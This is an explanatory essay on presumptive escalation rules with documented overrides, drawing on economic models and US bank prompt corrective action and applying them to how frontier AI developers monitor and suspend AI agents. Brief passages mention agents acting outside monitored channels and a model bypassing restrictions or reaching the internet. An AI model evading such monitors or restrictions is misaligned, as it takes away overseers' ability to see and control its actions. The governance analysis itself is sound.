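# Presumptive escalation with documented override in AI companies

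## Automatic, discretionary and presumptive responses to a breached limit

Under presumptive escalation, a company sets a limit on something it measures and states in advance what will happen if the measurement passes that limit, such as the suspension of a service. That consequence follows unless someone with authority sets it aside on the record. The design falls between an automatic response, which nobody can stop, and a discretionary one, which the company decides on only after the breach. Banks, courts, hospitals and central banks have all tried versions of it. The newest candidates are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

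### Terms and a running example

A risk indicator is a quantity that a company tracks because it signals rising risk. A bank usually has between several hundred and a few thousand of them, according to *Key risk indicators (KRIs)*, a glossary entry from the trade publication Risk.net. A limit is the value of an indicator that the company has said in advance it will not exceed. Banks set limits from the top down. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) with the largest banks in mind. Under this standard, a bank's board of directors approves a statement of how much risk the whole bank will take, and limits divide that total among business lines and kinds of risk. The limits should be measurable and not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective".

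A breach occurs when an indicator passes its limit. The default consequence is what happens after a breach unless someone with authority stops it, and an override is a decision to set that consequence aside in a particular case.

AI companies have been writing rules roughly like this since late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how a developer will handle the most severe risks from its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their central device as the if-then commitment. For example, if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. Developers typically apply two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and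 Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's survey of its own members' practice. The first concerns whether a model's abilities could enable extreme harm, and the second concerns whether the model, with safeguards added, is safe enough to deploy or train further.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter response. It pairs each key risk indicator, such as a model's performance on a set of hacking tasks, with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. If the safeguard can't reach the required level, the developer pauses development until it can.

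This section uses one invented case throughout. A developer lets AI agents work on its internal systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, in this case by editing code, running experiments and moving files. A monitoring system checks the agents' actions but misses some. The developer tracks the share that goes unmonitored and sets a limit of 2%. One Tuesday the share reaches 3.5%. If the agents take 200,000 actions a day, that is 7,000 unmonitored actions, compared with the 4,000 the limit allows. The default consequence is to suspend the agents' access to the developer's systems.

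The setting is realistic enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from November 2026, has a section on testing and closely monitoring the models that the company deploys internally. The crisp number is less so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers, and they found none that set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get round them. (In the vocabulary of Campos and colleagues, the share of unmonitored actions is a control indicator, since it measures a safeguard. "Risk indicator" will do for both, because a breach of either raises the same question of what happens next.)

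### Who can decide

The chief executive usually makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model. Stelling and colleagues judged that in most of the twelve companies the chief executive kept substantial discretion, without enough challenge from the board. A risk or safety officer, where one exists, watches the limits and either advises the chief executive or has to approve certain decisions. Only Anthropic had a dedicated post of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from its framework whether the officer's main role was to make decisions or to challenge them.

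The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can overrule them, but it meets only occasionally and relies on management for much of its information. Under the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that the company began rewriting in August 2026, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Outside reviewers can examine and report, but they don't normally have the power to stop anything. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that now evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

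So the people who can set a default consequence aside tend to be the people whose plans it would upset.

### The same Tuesday under three rules

Under an automatic rule, a breached limit triggers the consequence regardless of anyone's opinion. Software withdraws the agents' credentials within minutes of the 3.5% reading, without anyone consulting the chief executive. If the reading is correct, this ends the exposure. The design is attractive because no one has a decision to make, so engineers who object have no one to pressure.

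An automatic rule takes effect even when the measurement is wrong. Suppose that 3,500 of the 7,000 actions did pass through the monitor but their records arrived late. The true share was then 1.75%, inside the limit, and the company has halted a day's work because of a logging delay. The opposite error is harder to notice and probably worse. If the agents take some of their actions through a channel that the log doesn't cover, those actions aren't counted, so the measured share stays under 2% and the agents keep working.

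Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's pre-deployment evaluations as proxies, and says that the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a holistic judgement of all the evidence. This is a sensible way to treat weak measurements, but it means that the framework's default of not deploying a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level starts from a judgement rather than a test result. People could therefore put pressure on that judgement before anyone considers an override.

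Automatic rules make most sense where minutes matter and a false alarm does little harm. OpenAI uses one in training. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reported that a job stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company also has a stop that works on command and ends a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure does not include the time people take to give the order.

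Under a discretionary rule, leaders decide how to respond each time a limit is breached. Unlike an automatic rule, they can ask an engineer whether the log is broken, or cut off only the most sensitive systems. They can also respond to trouble that no indicator covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after seeing behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed, and restored limited access once it had built new evaluations and safeguards.

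But the agents keep running until the meeting reaches a decision, even if it is postponed. The meeting also takes place under pressure to continue. Suppose a product ships on Friday and half the engineers rely on the agents to finish it. The reasons to carry on are specific: the date, the customers, the fix that is nearly ready, and the small gap between 3.5% and 2%, while the reason to stop is a chance that one of several thousand unwatched actions does some damage. Leaders who set the limit in good faith when things were quiet can talk themselves out of it in an afternoon, and they don't have to record their reasons.

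Published AI frameworks mostly leave the response to a breached limit to the company's discretion. Most of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues read use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development, and it is not clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

Leaders have used that freedom differently. In August 2026 OpenAI halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Days earlier Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary as long as they held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The contrast doesn't show that either company gave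 way to commercial pressure, because they had different models and safeguards. But both were heading for stock market listings at the time, so an outsider can't easily rule it out. Discretion leaves room for this doubt even when leaders use it well.

Under a presumptive rule, the suspension goes ahead unless someone with authority overrides it on the record. The agents lose access even if the chief executive is on a plane, or if everyone in the room is uneasy and nobody wants to sign. Inaction now leads to the cautious outcome, and anyone who wants the agents to carry on has to get an override. The late log records can still change the result, which they could not do under the automatic rule. If an engineer finds them, the head of engineering writes up what happened, and the safety officer checks the account and signs, the agents keep working. Economists who study rules for governments and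 central banks call this kind of provision an escape clause.

### The four conditions on an override

A documented override is valid only when it meets certain conditions. If informal approval were enough to override the limit, the rule would effectively be discretionary. The full version has four conditions, and some rules require fewer.

- Written reasons oblige the person who overrides to state a case that others can check later, here that 3,500 records arrived late and that the true share was 1.75%.
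- A second signature, from someone who doesn't answer for Friday's release, is there so that one person under pressure can't decide alone.
- A time limit, say until Friday evening, makes the exception lapse by itself, so that carrying on any longer takes a fresh decision (a bank's temporary excess, a permission to stay above a limit for a stated time and amount, works like this).
- Disclosure to the board, a regulator or the public puts the override in front of people who did not make it and may object, which is also the idea behind "comply or explain" in corporate governance codes.

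Even with all four in place, a presumptive rule can become discretionary or automatic in practice while its wording stays the same. A company can detect this by tracking the override rate, the share of breaches in which the default consequence was set aside. If the developer breaches its 2% limit ten times in a year and overrides the default nine times, staff have probably learned to treat the form as a formality and copy the reasons from the previous one. If the form is so long, or signing it so risky for a career, that nobody ever overrides, the rate is zero and the company again suspends its agents even when the only problem is slow logs.

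Someone has to read the reasons on file to interpret the override rate, which is a good argument for keeping them. Nine overrides in ten breaches might mean that leaders are excusing breaches too readily, or that the log is faulty and needs fixing. A rate of zero might mean that all ten breaches were real.

The evidence of decay at AI companies is indirect. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened, without clear justification, as developers revised their frameworks. Those were changes to the rules themselves, but a company can also override a rule repeatedly without changing its text.

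OpenAI already runs a presumptive rule on a small scale. Before restoring access to its long-running model, it added several safeguards, including a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work. When the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it since to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The user who judges the alarm is also the one waiting for the result, and OpenAI doesn't describe anyone else who has to agree.

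## Why allow an override, and what it should cost

Economists describe the choice between automatic rules and discretion as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Leaders know more about a particular breach than the company did when it set the limit, but they also want the work to continue. Allowing an override but attaching a burden to it is a compromise, and much of the theory concerns how heavy that burden should be and who should bear it.

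Leaders can still ignore a rule that has no override. The economists Halac and Yared (2014) point out that some countries have formal escape clauses in their budget rules, while France and Germany dropped their rules less formally in 2003. An informal override leaves no reasons for anyone to check and no end date.

### A small model of the cost

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An indicator has passed its limit, so the company stops by default unless its leaders override. Stopping is worth 0. Carrying on is worth *s* to society, which is positive if the alarm was false or people badly need the service, and negative if the danger is real. Carrying on is worth *s* + *b* to the leaders, where *b* is their bias from the bonus, the release date or the lead over a rival. An override costs them *c* in effort, embarrassment or risk to their jobs. They override when *s*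 + *b* > *c*, or *s* > *c* − *b*. An override benefits society when *s* > 0, so the right cost equals the bias.

Suppose that *s* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and that *b* is 0.4.

| Cost of an override | Leaders override when | Override rate | Harmful overrides, as a share of breaches | Default wrongly applied, as a share of breaches | Average value to society per breach |
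|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *s* > −0.4 | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | *s* > 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | *s* > 0.3 | 35% | 0% | 15% | 0.23 |
| No override allowed | never | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

When overriding is free, two in seven overrides do harm. At a cost of 0.4, the leaders make exactly the decisions society would make. At 0.7, they make no harmful overrides but also give up some good ones, and the company wrongly applies the default in 15% of breaches.

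The ban on overrides looks terrible here only because the model assumes a breach is good news as often as bad. If the company had chosen its limit well, most breaches would be bad news. If *s* runs from −1 to 0.25 instead, the right override rate is 20%, and a free override is worth about −0.04 per breach, which is worse than a ban. The right override rate therefore depends on how often a breach is bad news.

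In this model, setting the cost slightly too high or slightly too low does little damage, and the damage is equal either way. It is no longer equal if outsiders bear most of the harm. If each harmful override does ten times the damage that the leaders take into account, then under the original range an override with no cost is worth −0.15 per breach, while one with a cost of 0.7 is still worth 0.23. A company that can't measure its leaders' bias should probably err toward a higher cost.

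The bias also changes. A cost of 0.4 is right for a bias of 0.4, but if a rival's launch doubles the bias to 0.8, the same cost gives a 70% override rate, the same as a bias of 0.4 with no cost. At a bias of 1.4, the leaders override every time. A fixed cost therefore restrains leaders least when they most want to carry on, and those are the occasions the rule exists for.

The table assumes that the cost is a transfer from the leaders to someone else, as when a forfeited bonus goes back to the company. If the cost is pure waste, such as a week of everybody's time spent on forms, society loses it too. An override that costs 0.4 is then worth 0.05 per breach on average, compared with 0.21 for an override with no cost. In this model, a wholly wasteful cost, however small, never does enough good to make up for the waste.

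### Checking the claim

A cost for overriding discourages honest and exaggerated claims alike, because leaders bear it either way. Checking a claim can tell the two apart, but it has its own cost. Halac and Yared work out the best rule for this situation in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020).

Their model has a principal, such as a company's headquarters, and an agent, such as the manager of a division. The agent chooses how much to spend. Only the agent knows how much is needed, and the agent always wants to spend somewhat more. The principal can pay for an audit, which reveals the exact need. The principal decides in advance which amounts the agent may choose without an audit and what will happen after an audit.

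Without audits, and under fairly mild assumptions about how needs vary, the best rule is a plain spending limit. With cheap audits, the best rule is what Halac and Yared call a threshold with an escape clause, which has two cut-offs. An agent whose need is below the lower cut-off spends freely. An agent whose need is between the two spends up to the limit, but would like more. An agent whose need is above the upper cut-off asks for an audit and receives the efficient amount, meaning the amount the true need justifies. The principal punishes any agent who asks for an audit with a need below the upper cut-off.

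In the developer's case, a team could let the unmonitored share of its agents' actions run up to 2% without asking anyone. A team with a reason to run at 2.2% would have to stay at 2%, because investigating the claim would take more work than the extra 0.2% is worth. A team with a real need for 4% would ask, and would get it after someone checked.

Under the rule, the principal never audits everyone, because it is cheaper to let the agents with the smallest needs take the lowest efficient amount unchecked. Once audits are cheap enough, though, it is better to audit all the highest claims. If some of those claims went unchecked, an agent with a middling need could avoid an audit by exaggerating enough. To deter that, the principal would have to set the amounts for the unchecked high claims so high that some agents whose needs really are in that range would overspend. The loss from that overspending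 has a minimum size that doesn't depend on the cost of an audit, so when audits are cheap enough, checking all the highest claims costs less than accepting the loss.

In the paper's quadratic case, the principal's loss is half the square of the gap between spending and need, and the agent always wants to spend a fixed amount β more than is needed. In the paper's figures, needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and β is 0.12. If the agent can spend freely, the principal's loss is therefore 0.12²/2, or 0.0072. Without audits, the best ceiling on spending is 1.38.

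If an audit costs 0.0002, the best limit falls to 0.52 under the paper's formulas, and the principal audits every need above 0.54. That is 96% of cases, so the escape clause becomes the normal route. The example is extreme, but it shows that people may often ask to exceed a good limit. If checking is nearly free and reliable, a company can set a very tight limit and handle a steady flow of requests. A high number of requests is a bad sign only when the checks on them are poor.

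At higher audit costs the result can fail. In the quadratic case, once an audit costs more than β²/2 (here 0.0072), a threshold with an escape clause does worse than having no audits. Some auditing is still worthwhile if an audit costs less than 2β²/3 (here 0.0096) and the range of needs is wider than 6β, but the principal should audit only a middle band of needs. An agent whose need is just below the band can't exaggerate slightly without being audited, and exaggerating enough to get past the band would mean spending more than even a biased agent wants. This deters exaggeration without the cost of auditing the largest claims. At an audit cost of 0.008, the paper's version of this rule reduces the principal's expected loss by about 6% compared with the plain ceiling.

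For an AI developer, this would mean investigating medium-sized breaches and letting the largest ones through, which no one would defend in public. The paper has two results that rule this out in circumstances a company is likely to face. If the agent's bias is so extreme that the agent always prefers more, it would gladly commit a breach above the investigated range, and the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile at all. Leaders racing a rival may be close to this case.

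The other result concerns a principal who can't fully commit to its rules. To audit only the middle, the principal must let some agents spend more than their audit justified, since otherwise they wouldn't have asked for one. It must also punish agents who asked without good cause, even when both sides would by then prefer the efficient amount. Halac and Yared doubt that a headquarters could stick to this once it had learned the truth, so they also study a principal who always audits on request but can revise the permitted amounts afterwards. Under a further technical condition, the threshold with an escape clause is then the best rule whenever auditing is worth its cost.

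How burdensome an override should be depends on whether the principal can threaten to punish frivolous requests. If so, the principal should make asking effortless, because the threat alone deters them. Without that threat, the principal has to give the efficient amount to anyone who asks. Only the burden of asking then holds back trivial requests, and Halac and Yared note that the principal may want that burden to be above zero. Most boards are surely in this weaker position, since a board that has just learned a breach was harmless isn't going to discipline the chief executive for taking up its time. That is a reason to make overriding somewhat burdensome from the start.

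Penalties also have a ceiling. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that governments comply with their own fiscal limits only about half the time. In this later model, there are no audits, the government can always break the limit, and the worst available penalty is finite and hurts society as well. The best rule imposes no penalty for staying within the limit and the maximum penalty for exceeding it. The weaker that maximum is, the looser the limit should be. If penalties are weak and large shocks are rare, the best rule allows for some breaches when such shocks come, so a breach doesn't prove that the rule has failed.

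This seems at odds with the small model above, where a moderate, well-judged penalty worked best. The results differ because society shares the harm of the penalty in the 2022 model, so spreading small penalties over many cases is too wasteful. For a company, the result about weak penalties is more useful. If a board can't do much to a chief executive who exceeds the limit, a very strict limit mainly produces breaches. But a looser limit also permits more risk, so it may be better to strengthen the penalty and tighten the limit together, as the paper recommends for governments.

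### An override as a threat

Some overrides have an effect even if no one uses them. The standard example comes from central banking. A government that controls monetary policy is tempted to raise employment through unexpected inflation. Workers and firms anticipate this when they set wages, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This lowers inflation, but such a banker does too little to help when a severe shock hits.

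In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) added a power for the government to override the central banker at a cost to itself. The override is worth that cost only in an extreme crisis, so the banker can set policy in ordinary times without fear of being overridden. In an extreme crisis, the banker knows the government would use the override, and eases policy without waiting for it to step in.

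According to *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002), Lohmann's arrangement does better than either an independent banker who shares the public's preferences or a conservative one whom nobody can override. But the government has to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overriding precisely, which Mihov and Sibert call implausible. People also have to believe that the government will step in during a crisis and stay out otherwise. And no one can define "extreme" exactly, so an opportunistic government can announce an emergency when it merely wants lower interest rates.

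In a company, the chief executive's influence may not show up in the override rate. Suppose a safety officer can lift a suspension, and the chief executive can overrule the officer at a cost of 0.4. With a bias of 0.4, the chief executive will overrule whenever *s* is above 0. The officer can foresee this and may as well lift the suspension first. The decisions are right, but the chief executive never overrides anything or writes down a reason. If the bias doubles to 0.8, the officer gives way in 70% of breaches and two in seven of those decisions do harm, but the chief executive's override rate is still zero. For the override rate to be meaningful, the company has to count every decision to lift the default, including those by the officer who is supposed to defend it.

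Mihov and Sibert suggest a way to create a cost without choosing its size. In their model, two policymakers with overlapping terms set inflation together, and the central bank publishes each member's vote. A newcomer who privately favours inflation has a reason to vote against it at first, because a reputation for toughness is useful later. When a shock is large enough, responding to it is worth more than the reputation. Over a wide range of assumptions, the committee does better than either a strict zero-inflation rule or a single policymaker with full discretion. This works because people can see who voted for what and the newcomer will still be in office next time.

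In a later article, Lohmann observed that one group of scholars in effect treats the political cost of overriding a monetary institution as infinite, while another treats it as zero. The first assumption corresponds to the automatic rule and the second to the discretionary rule. Lohmann took a middle position, arguing that politicians interfere with some institutions some of the time.

### When people expect the override

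In Lohmann's account, it helps that people can anticipate an override. Obstfeld (1991) showed in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* that this anticipation can also do serious damage. He considered a country that fixes its exchange rate but may devalue in a crisis, which would do its leaders some political harm. Members of the European Monetary System were in roughly that position at the time.

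Workers and employers agree on wages before a shock hits employment, based partly on where they expect the exchange rate to go. After seeing the shock, the government either holds the rate or devalues. Devaluing lowers real wages and brings back some jobs, so the government does it when the shock is bad enough to justify the political cost.

Now suppose people come to think a devaluation is likely. They negotiate higher wages to protect themselves. Those wages would cause more unemployment if the government held the rate, so a smaller shock is now enough to make devaluing worthwhile, and devaluation does become more likely. The same political cost can therefore be consistent with people trusting the fixed rate or with people not trusting it.

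In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, society sets the political cost of devaluing so that the government devalues in 13.5% of periods. The same cost also supports a second outcome, in which the government devalues in 44.6% of periods. Obstfeld scores each outcome by how much larger the economy's shocks would have to be to do equal damage under an ideal binding rule, so lower is better. The intended outcome scores 190%, a permanently fixed rate 216% and the second outcome 265%. The escape clause is therefore better than a rigid rule if people trust it and worse if they don't. In the second outcome, unemployment is also higher in the periods when the government doesn't devalue, because people set wages expecting that it might.

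Another example has three possible outcomes. In the intended one, the government devalues in 13% of periods. In the worst, it devalues nearly every time, and the country is hardly better off than if it had no rule. But where the government has little to gain from surprise inflation and is fairly unwilling to accommodate higher wages, there is only one outcome, and the escape clause works better than either a fixed exchange rate or full discretion.

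After the European Exchange Rate Mechanism collapsed in 1992–93, Obstfeld argued in *The Logic of Currency Crises* that such crises can happen simply because market participants expect them, and that these expectations can make even a fairly credible exchange rate fragile.

Like traders in a currency market, a company's staff and customers plan around what they expect. In the invented model, with the bias and the cost both at 0.4, the override rate depends on what the engineers expect. If they believe that a suspension will hold, they keep a manual process ready, stopping is worth 0 as before, and the leaders override half of all breaches. If they expect an override, they don't keep a manual process ready. Stopping then does damage worth 0.5, so the leaders override whenever *s* is above −0.5. That is 75% of breaches, so the engineers' expectation is usually correct.

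Each of those overrides is correct when it is made, because once the manual process is gone, carrying on is better than stopping. An honest leader could say so in writing. Yet the average value to society per breach has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.06 (ignoring the expense of keeping the manual process). A reviewer who reads the reasons one at a time would find nothing wrong with them, because the mistake happened earlier, when nobody made the suspension survivable.

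For the worst cases, Obstfeld proposes penalizing devaluation so heavily that no government would choose it, which amounts to giving up the escape clause. More elaborate penalties might work better, but designing them takes detailed knowledge of the economy that nobody has. A company has an easier option, which is to insist on the manual process.

### How well the models fit a company

Halac and Yared assume that an audit reveals the truth, but real checks of an AI system's behaviour are much weaker. Halac and Yared expect their results to hold roughly if audits are accurate enough. Very inaccurate audits become a form of "money burning", a burden that yields no information. Likewise, an override committee that can't tell a good case from a bad one may still deter overrides, but only in the way that a fee does.

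How accurate does a reviewer have to be? Take the invented model with a free override and a bias of 0.4, and add a reviewer who judges each request correctly 80% of the time. Harmful overrides fall from 20% of breaches to 4%, but the reviewer also blocks a fifth of the good ones. The average value per breach drops from 0.21 to about 0.19, so the company would have been better off without the reviewer, who needs to be right at least 86% of the time to be worth having. With a bias of 1, when the leaders would override everything, the same 80% reviewer raises the average from 0 to 0.15. Imperfect checking is worth most where the leaders are most biased. (A real reviewer would presumably catch the worst cases more easily than the marginal ones, which makes these figures somewhat pessimistic.)

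Weak evidence is also a reason to decide beforehand how much will be enough. In some models of persuasion, a principal gains nothing by committing in advance to how it will treat the evidence, provided that the agent wants the same outcome whatever the truth is. Silva (2020) showed in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* that this result depends on perfectly accurate evidence. A developer whose logs are unreliable therefore has some reason to write down, before any breach, how many recovered records it takes to lift a suspension.

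A harder problem is that the person asking for the override may control the evidence. In the theory, the principal runs the audit. In a company, the engineers who report that 3,500 log records arrived late may answer to the executive who wants the agents back at work. Suppose a reviewer approves any case that looks better than 0, and the leaders can make a case look 0.4 better than it is by choosing which tests to run and which logs to show. Every case with a true value above −0.4 then passes, and the override rate is 70% again, even though a reviewer approved each override. A review therefore does little good unless the reviewer can get the raw records without going through the leaders.

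The cost may also be nominal. If an override takes only a short form that an assistant fills in, the cost to the leaders might be 0.05. They then override 67.5% of breaches instead of 70%, and about a quarter of the overrides do harm, so the added procedure changes almost nothing. Obstfeld concluded that a personal cost on the decision-maker is necessary but not sufficient for an escape clause to work under discretion. His example was a pay cut that goes back into the public budget. A company could do much the same with bonuses, though few chief executives would propose it.

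Who sets the cost also matters. In these models the principal wants what is best for society, but a company's board answers to shareholders, who also gain when the work carries on. Suppose the board's bias is 0.2, half that of the leaders. It would choose a cost of 0.2. The leaders would then override 60% of breaches, and the board would consider this the right result even though one override in six would harm people outside the company.

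## The trigger and the consequence that follows unless someone stops it

Making an override harder has no effect unless the default consequence would happen without one. Some rules that look presumptive don't meet this condition. They require people to report a breach or hold a meeting, but the work continues until somebody decides to stop it.

The trigger should need no judgement. If a developer's agents lose access when more than 2% of their actions go unmonitored, a junior engineer can read "above 2% over the past 24 hours" off a screen. Deciding whether there has been "a significant loss of oversight" takes a discussion, and leaders with a release due that week will take part in it. Software or a named engineer on duty has to withdraw the access without asking permission first. The engineer also needs a deadline, say one hour, because a suspension due "promptly" can be put off for days.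 The suspension has to stay in place if nobody responds or if the decision-makers disagree, for example when the chief executive wants to restore access and the safety officer doesn't.

Now suppose that a breach only requires a risk committee to meet within 24 hours and consider a suspension. The agents then keep running if the committee says nothing, splits, or asks for more data. Say that two people have to agree before anything changes, and that each independently wants to stop after 60% of breaches. Under the meeting rule, the agents stop only if both people want to stop, which happens after 36% of breaches. With the same people and the same opinions, a presumptive rule would stop the agents after 84% of breaches, because they carry on only if both people want them to, which happens 16% of the time.

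Until 1991, American bank regulators had about as much freedom as the committee. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, covered 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. The three federal regulators could choose among many enforcement actions, but all preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, this neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. In a second paper that year, also titled *Bank Supervision*, GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and proposed a "tripwire" system to make them do so. Congress passed a version of this system in December 1991.

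### Mild and severe consequences

A severe default is harder to keep than a mild one, because leaders gain more by overriding it. In the model from the previous section, leaders override when *s* + *b*, the value to them of carrying on, exceeds the cost, here 0.4. If a milder default stops only half the agents' work, half as much is at stake, and leaders override only when half of *s* + *b* exceeds 0.4.

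| Share of the work that the default stops | Override rate with a bias of 0.4 | Override rate with a bias of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 70% |
| Half | 30% | 50% |
| A quarter | 0% | 10% |

The drawback of the mild default is that half the work continues even when the danger is real. The default also stays in force in some cases where the agents could safely have carried on, though less is lost each time.

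The usual answer is to grade the consequences, from mild at a lower limit to severe at a higher one. The developer might bar staff from starting new agents at 1%, cut off the most sensitive systems at 2% and suspend everything at 4%. People get used to seeing the rule take effect while little is at stake. They also get warning and time to prepare the manual process that makes a full suspension bearable.

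### How the law closes a failing bank

The 1991 law, known as prompt corrective action, is section 1831o of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. Its stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund. The trigger is a bank's capital, which is roughly its assets minus its debts and serves as its cushion against losses. Regulators sort banks into five categories by capital, and banks in the worst three face increasingly severe consequences.

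| Category | What follows | How the regulator can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | The bank may not pay dividends, must limit its growth, and must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days | By accepting the plan, which permits some growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | The regulator must take at least one action from a list, and the bank needs written approval to pay senior executives a bonus | By finding that an action the law presumes would not serve its purpose |
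| Critically undercapitalised | The regulator must appoint a receiver within 90 days | By documenting a better alternative, with the agreement of the deposit insurer |

In the middle category, the law presumes three of the listed actions. The regulator must make the bank sell shares or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies, and cap the interest it pays on deposits, unless the regulator determines that these steps would not help. The rule on bonuses affects executives personally. The regulator can't approve a bonus for them if the bank hasn't submitted an acceptable plan.

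The rule for the bottom category includes an almost complete documented override. Regulators set the category's threshold, but the law doesn't let them set it below tangible equity of 2% of total assets, so a bank with $10 billion in assets reaches it with at least $200 million of equity left. The bank's main federal regulator must then appoint a receiver within 90 days, who takes control of the bank and winds it up. The regulator may do something else only if it documents why that would better achieve the law's purpose and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees in writing.

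Receivership is the only one of these steps that the regulator can take alone. Even appointing a conservator, who would run the bank rather than close it, requires the FDIC's agreement. If the FDIC objects or doesn't reply, the regulator has no valid alternative and the receivership goes ahead. The FDIC is a sensible choice for the second signature because its fund pays if the delay goes badly. For some state-chartered banks, however, the FDIC is the main regulator, so both signatures come from one agency.

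The alternative expires after at most 90 days. The regulator must then appoint a receiver unless it makes a new determination, again with the FDIC's agreement.

Renewals can generally delay receivership for only about a year. The regulator must appoint a receiver, regardless of earlier determinations, if the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average over the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first entered that category. There is a demanding exception. The regulator and the FDIC must agree that the bank has positive net worth, has substantially complied with a plan that requires steady improvement, is profitable or on a sustainable path to profitability, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The head of the regulator and the chair of the FDIC must then both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

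The grounds for an override narrow over time. At 90 days a reasoned argument is enough, but after a year the regulator has to point to facts that someone can check in the bank's accounts.

One weakness is that the regulator has to carry out the default itself, and section 1831o contains no penalty for missing the date. If a failure costs the fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must investigate the supervision of the bank and report within six months, and the regulator must release the report on request. The prospect of an investigation may encourage officials to meet their deadlines, but the investigation happens only after the fund has lost the money.

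### When the trigger comes too late

Regulators had little need to apply the law in its first fifteen years. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). More than 300 banks failed in the crisis that began in 2007, at an estimated cost to the fund of almost $60 billion. Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories.

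Every one of those that failed cost the fund money. The losses were about as large, as a share of the bank's assets, as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process. The comparison leaves out banks that raised capital and survived because of the law, so it doesn't show that the law was useless. Regulators told GAO that the law encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But if early intervention was supposed to make failures cheaper, the similar losses suggest that it didn't.

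The main problem was that the trigger came too late. A bank's capital drops when the bank recognises its losses, and by then the bad loans are already on the books. GAO tested other measures, including the quality of a bank's assets and how easily it could raise cash, and found that they were important predictors of failure and better at identifying the banks that failed without ever going through the process. Once a bank has fallen below the capital standards, it may not recover, whatever the regulator does. The leaders' reasons for an override then hardly matter, because the default no longer achieves much.

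A review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) supports this reading. It concluded that regulators had implemented the rules appropriately, but that the rules' reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn had limited their effect.

Regulators could have acted sooner, because the law allows them to treat a bank in an unsafe condition as if it were one category lower, whatever its capital. They had also noticed the problems. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average, before they failed, yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days. The same agencies applied the mandatory rule properly but hesitated where they had a choice. This isn't a clean experiment, since evidence of trouble is stronger by the time capital falls, but it is about the best evidence available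 that a default can get people to act when they would otherwise wait.

The pattern returned in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, costing the fund an estimated $20 billion and $2.5 billion respectively, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Supervisors had identified numerous concerns at both banks as early as 2018, but GAO found that they issued no enforcement actions. Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023) describes the sequence at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve downgraded the bank in June 2022, began work on an enforcement action in August, and, with no deadline to finish, was still working on it when the bank failed seven months later.

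At Signature Bank, the concerns were about management and access to cash, and the FDIC didn't substantially downgrade the bank until the day before it failed.

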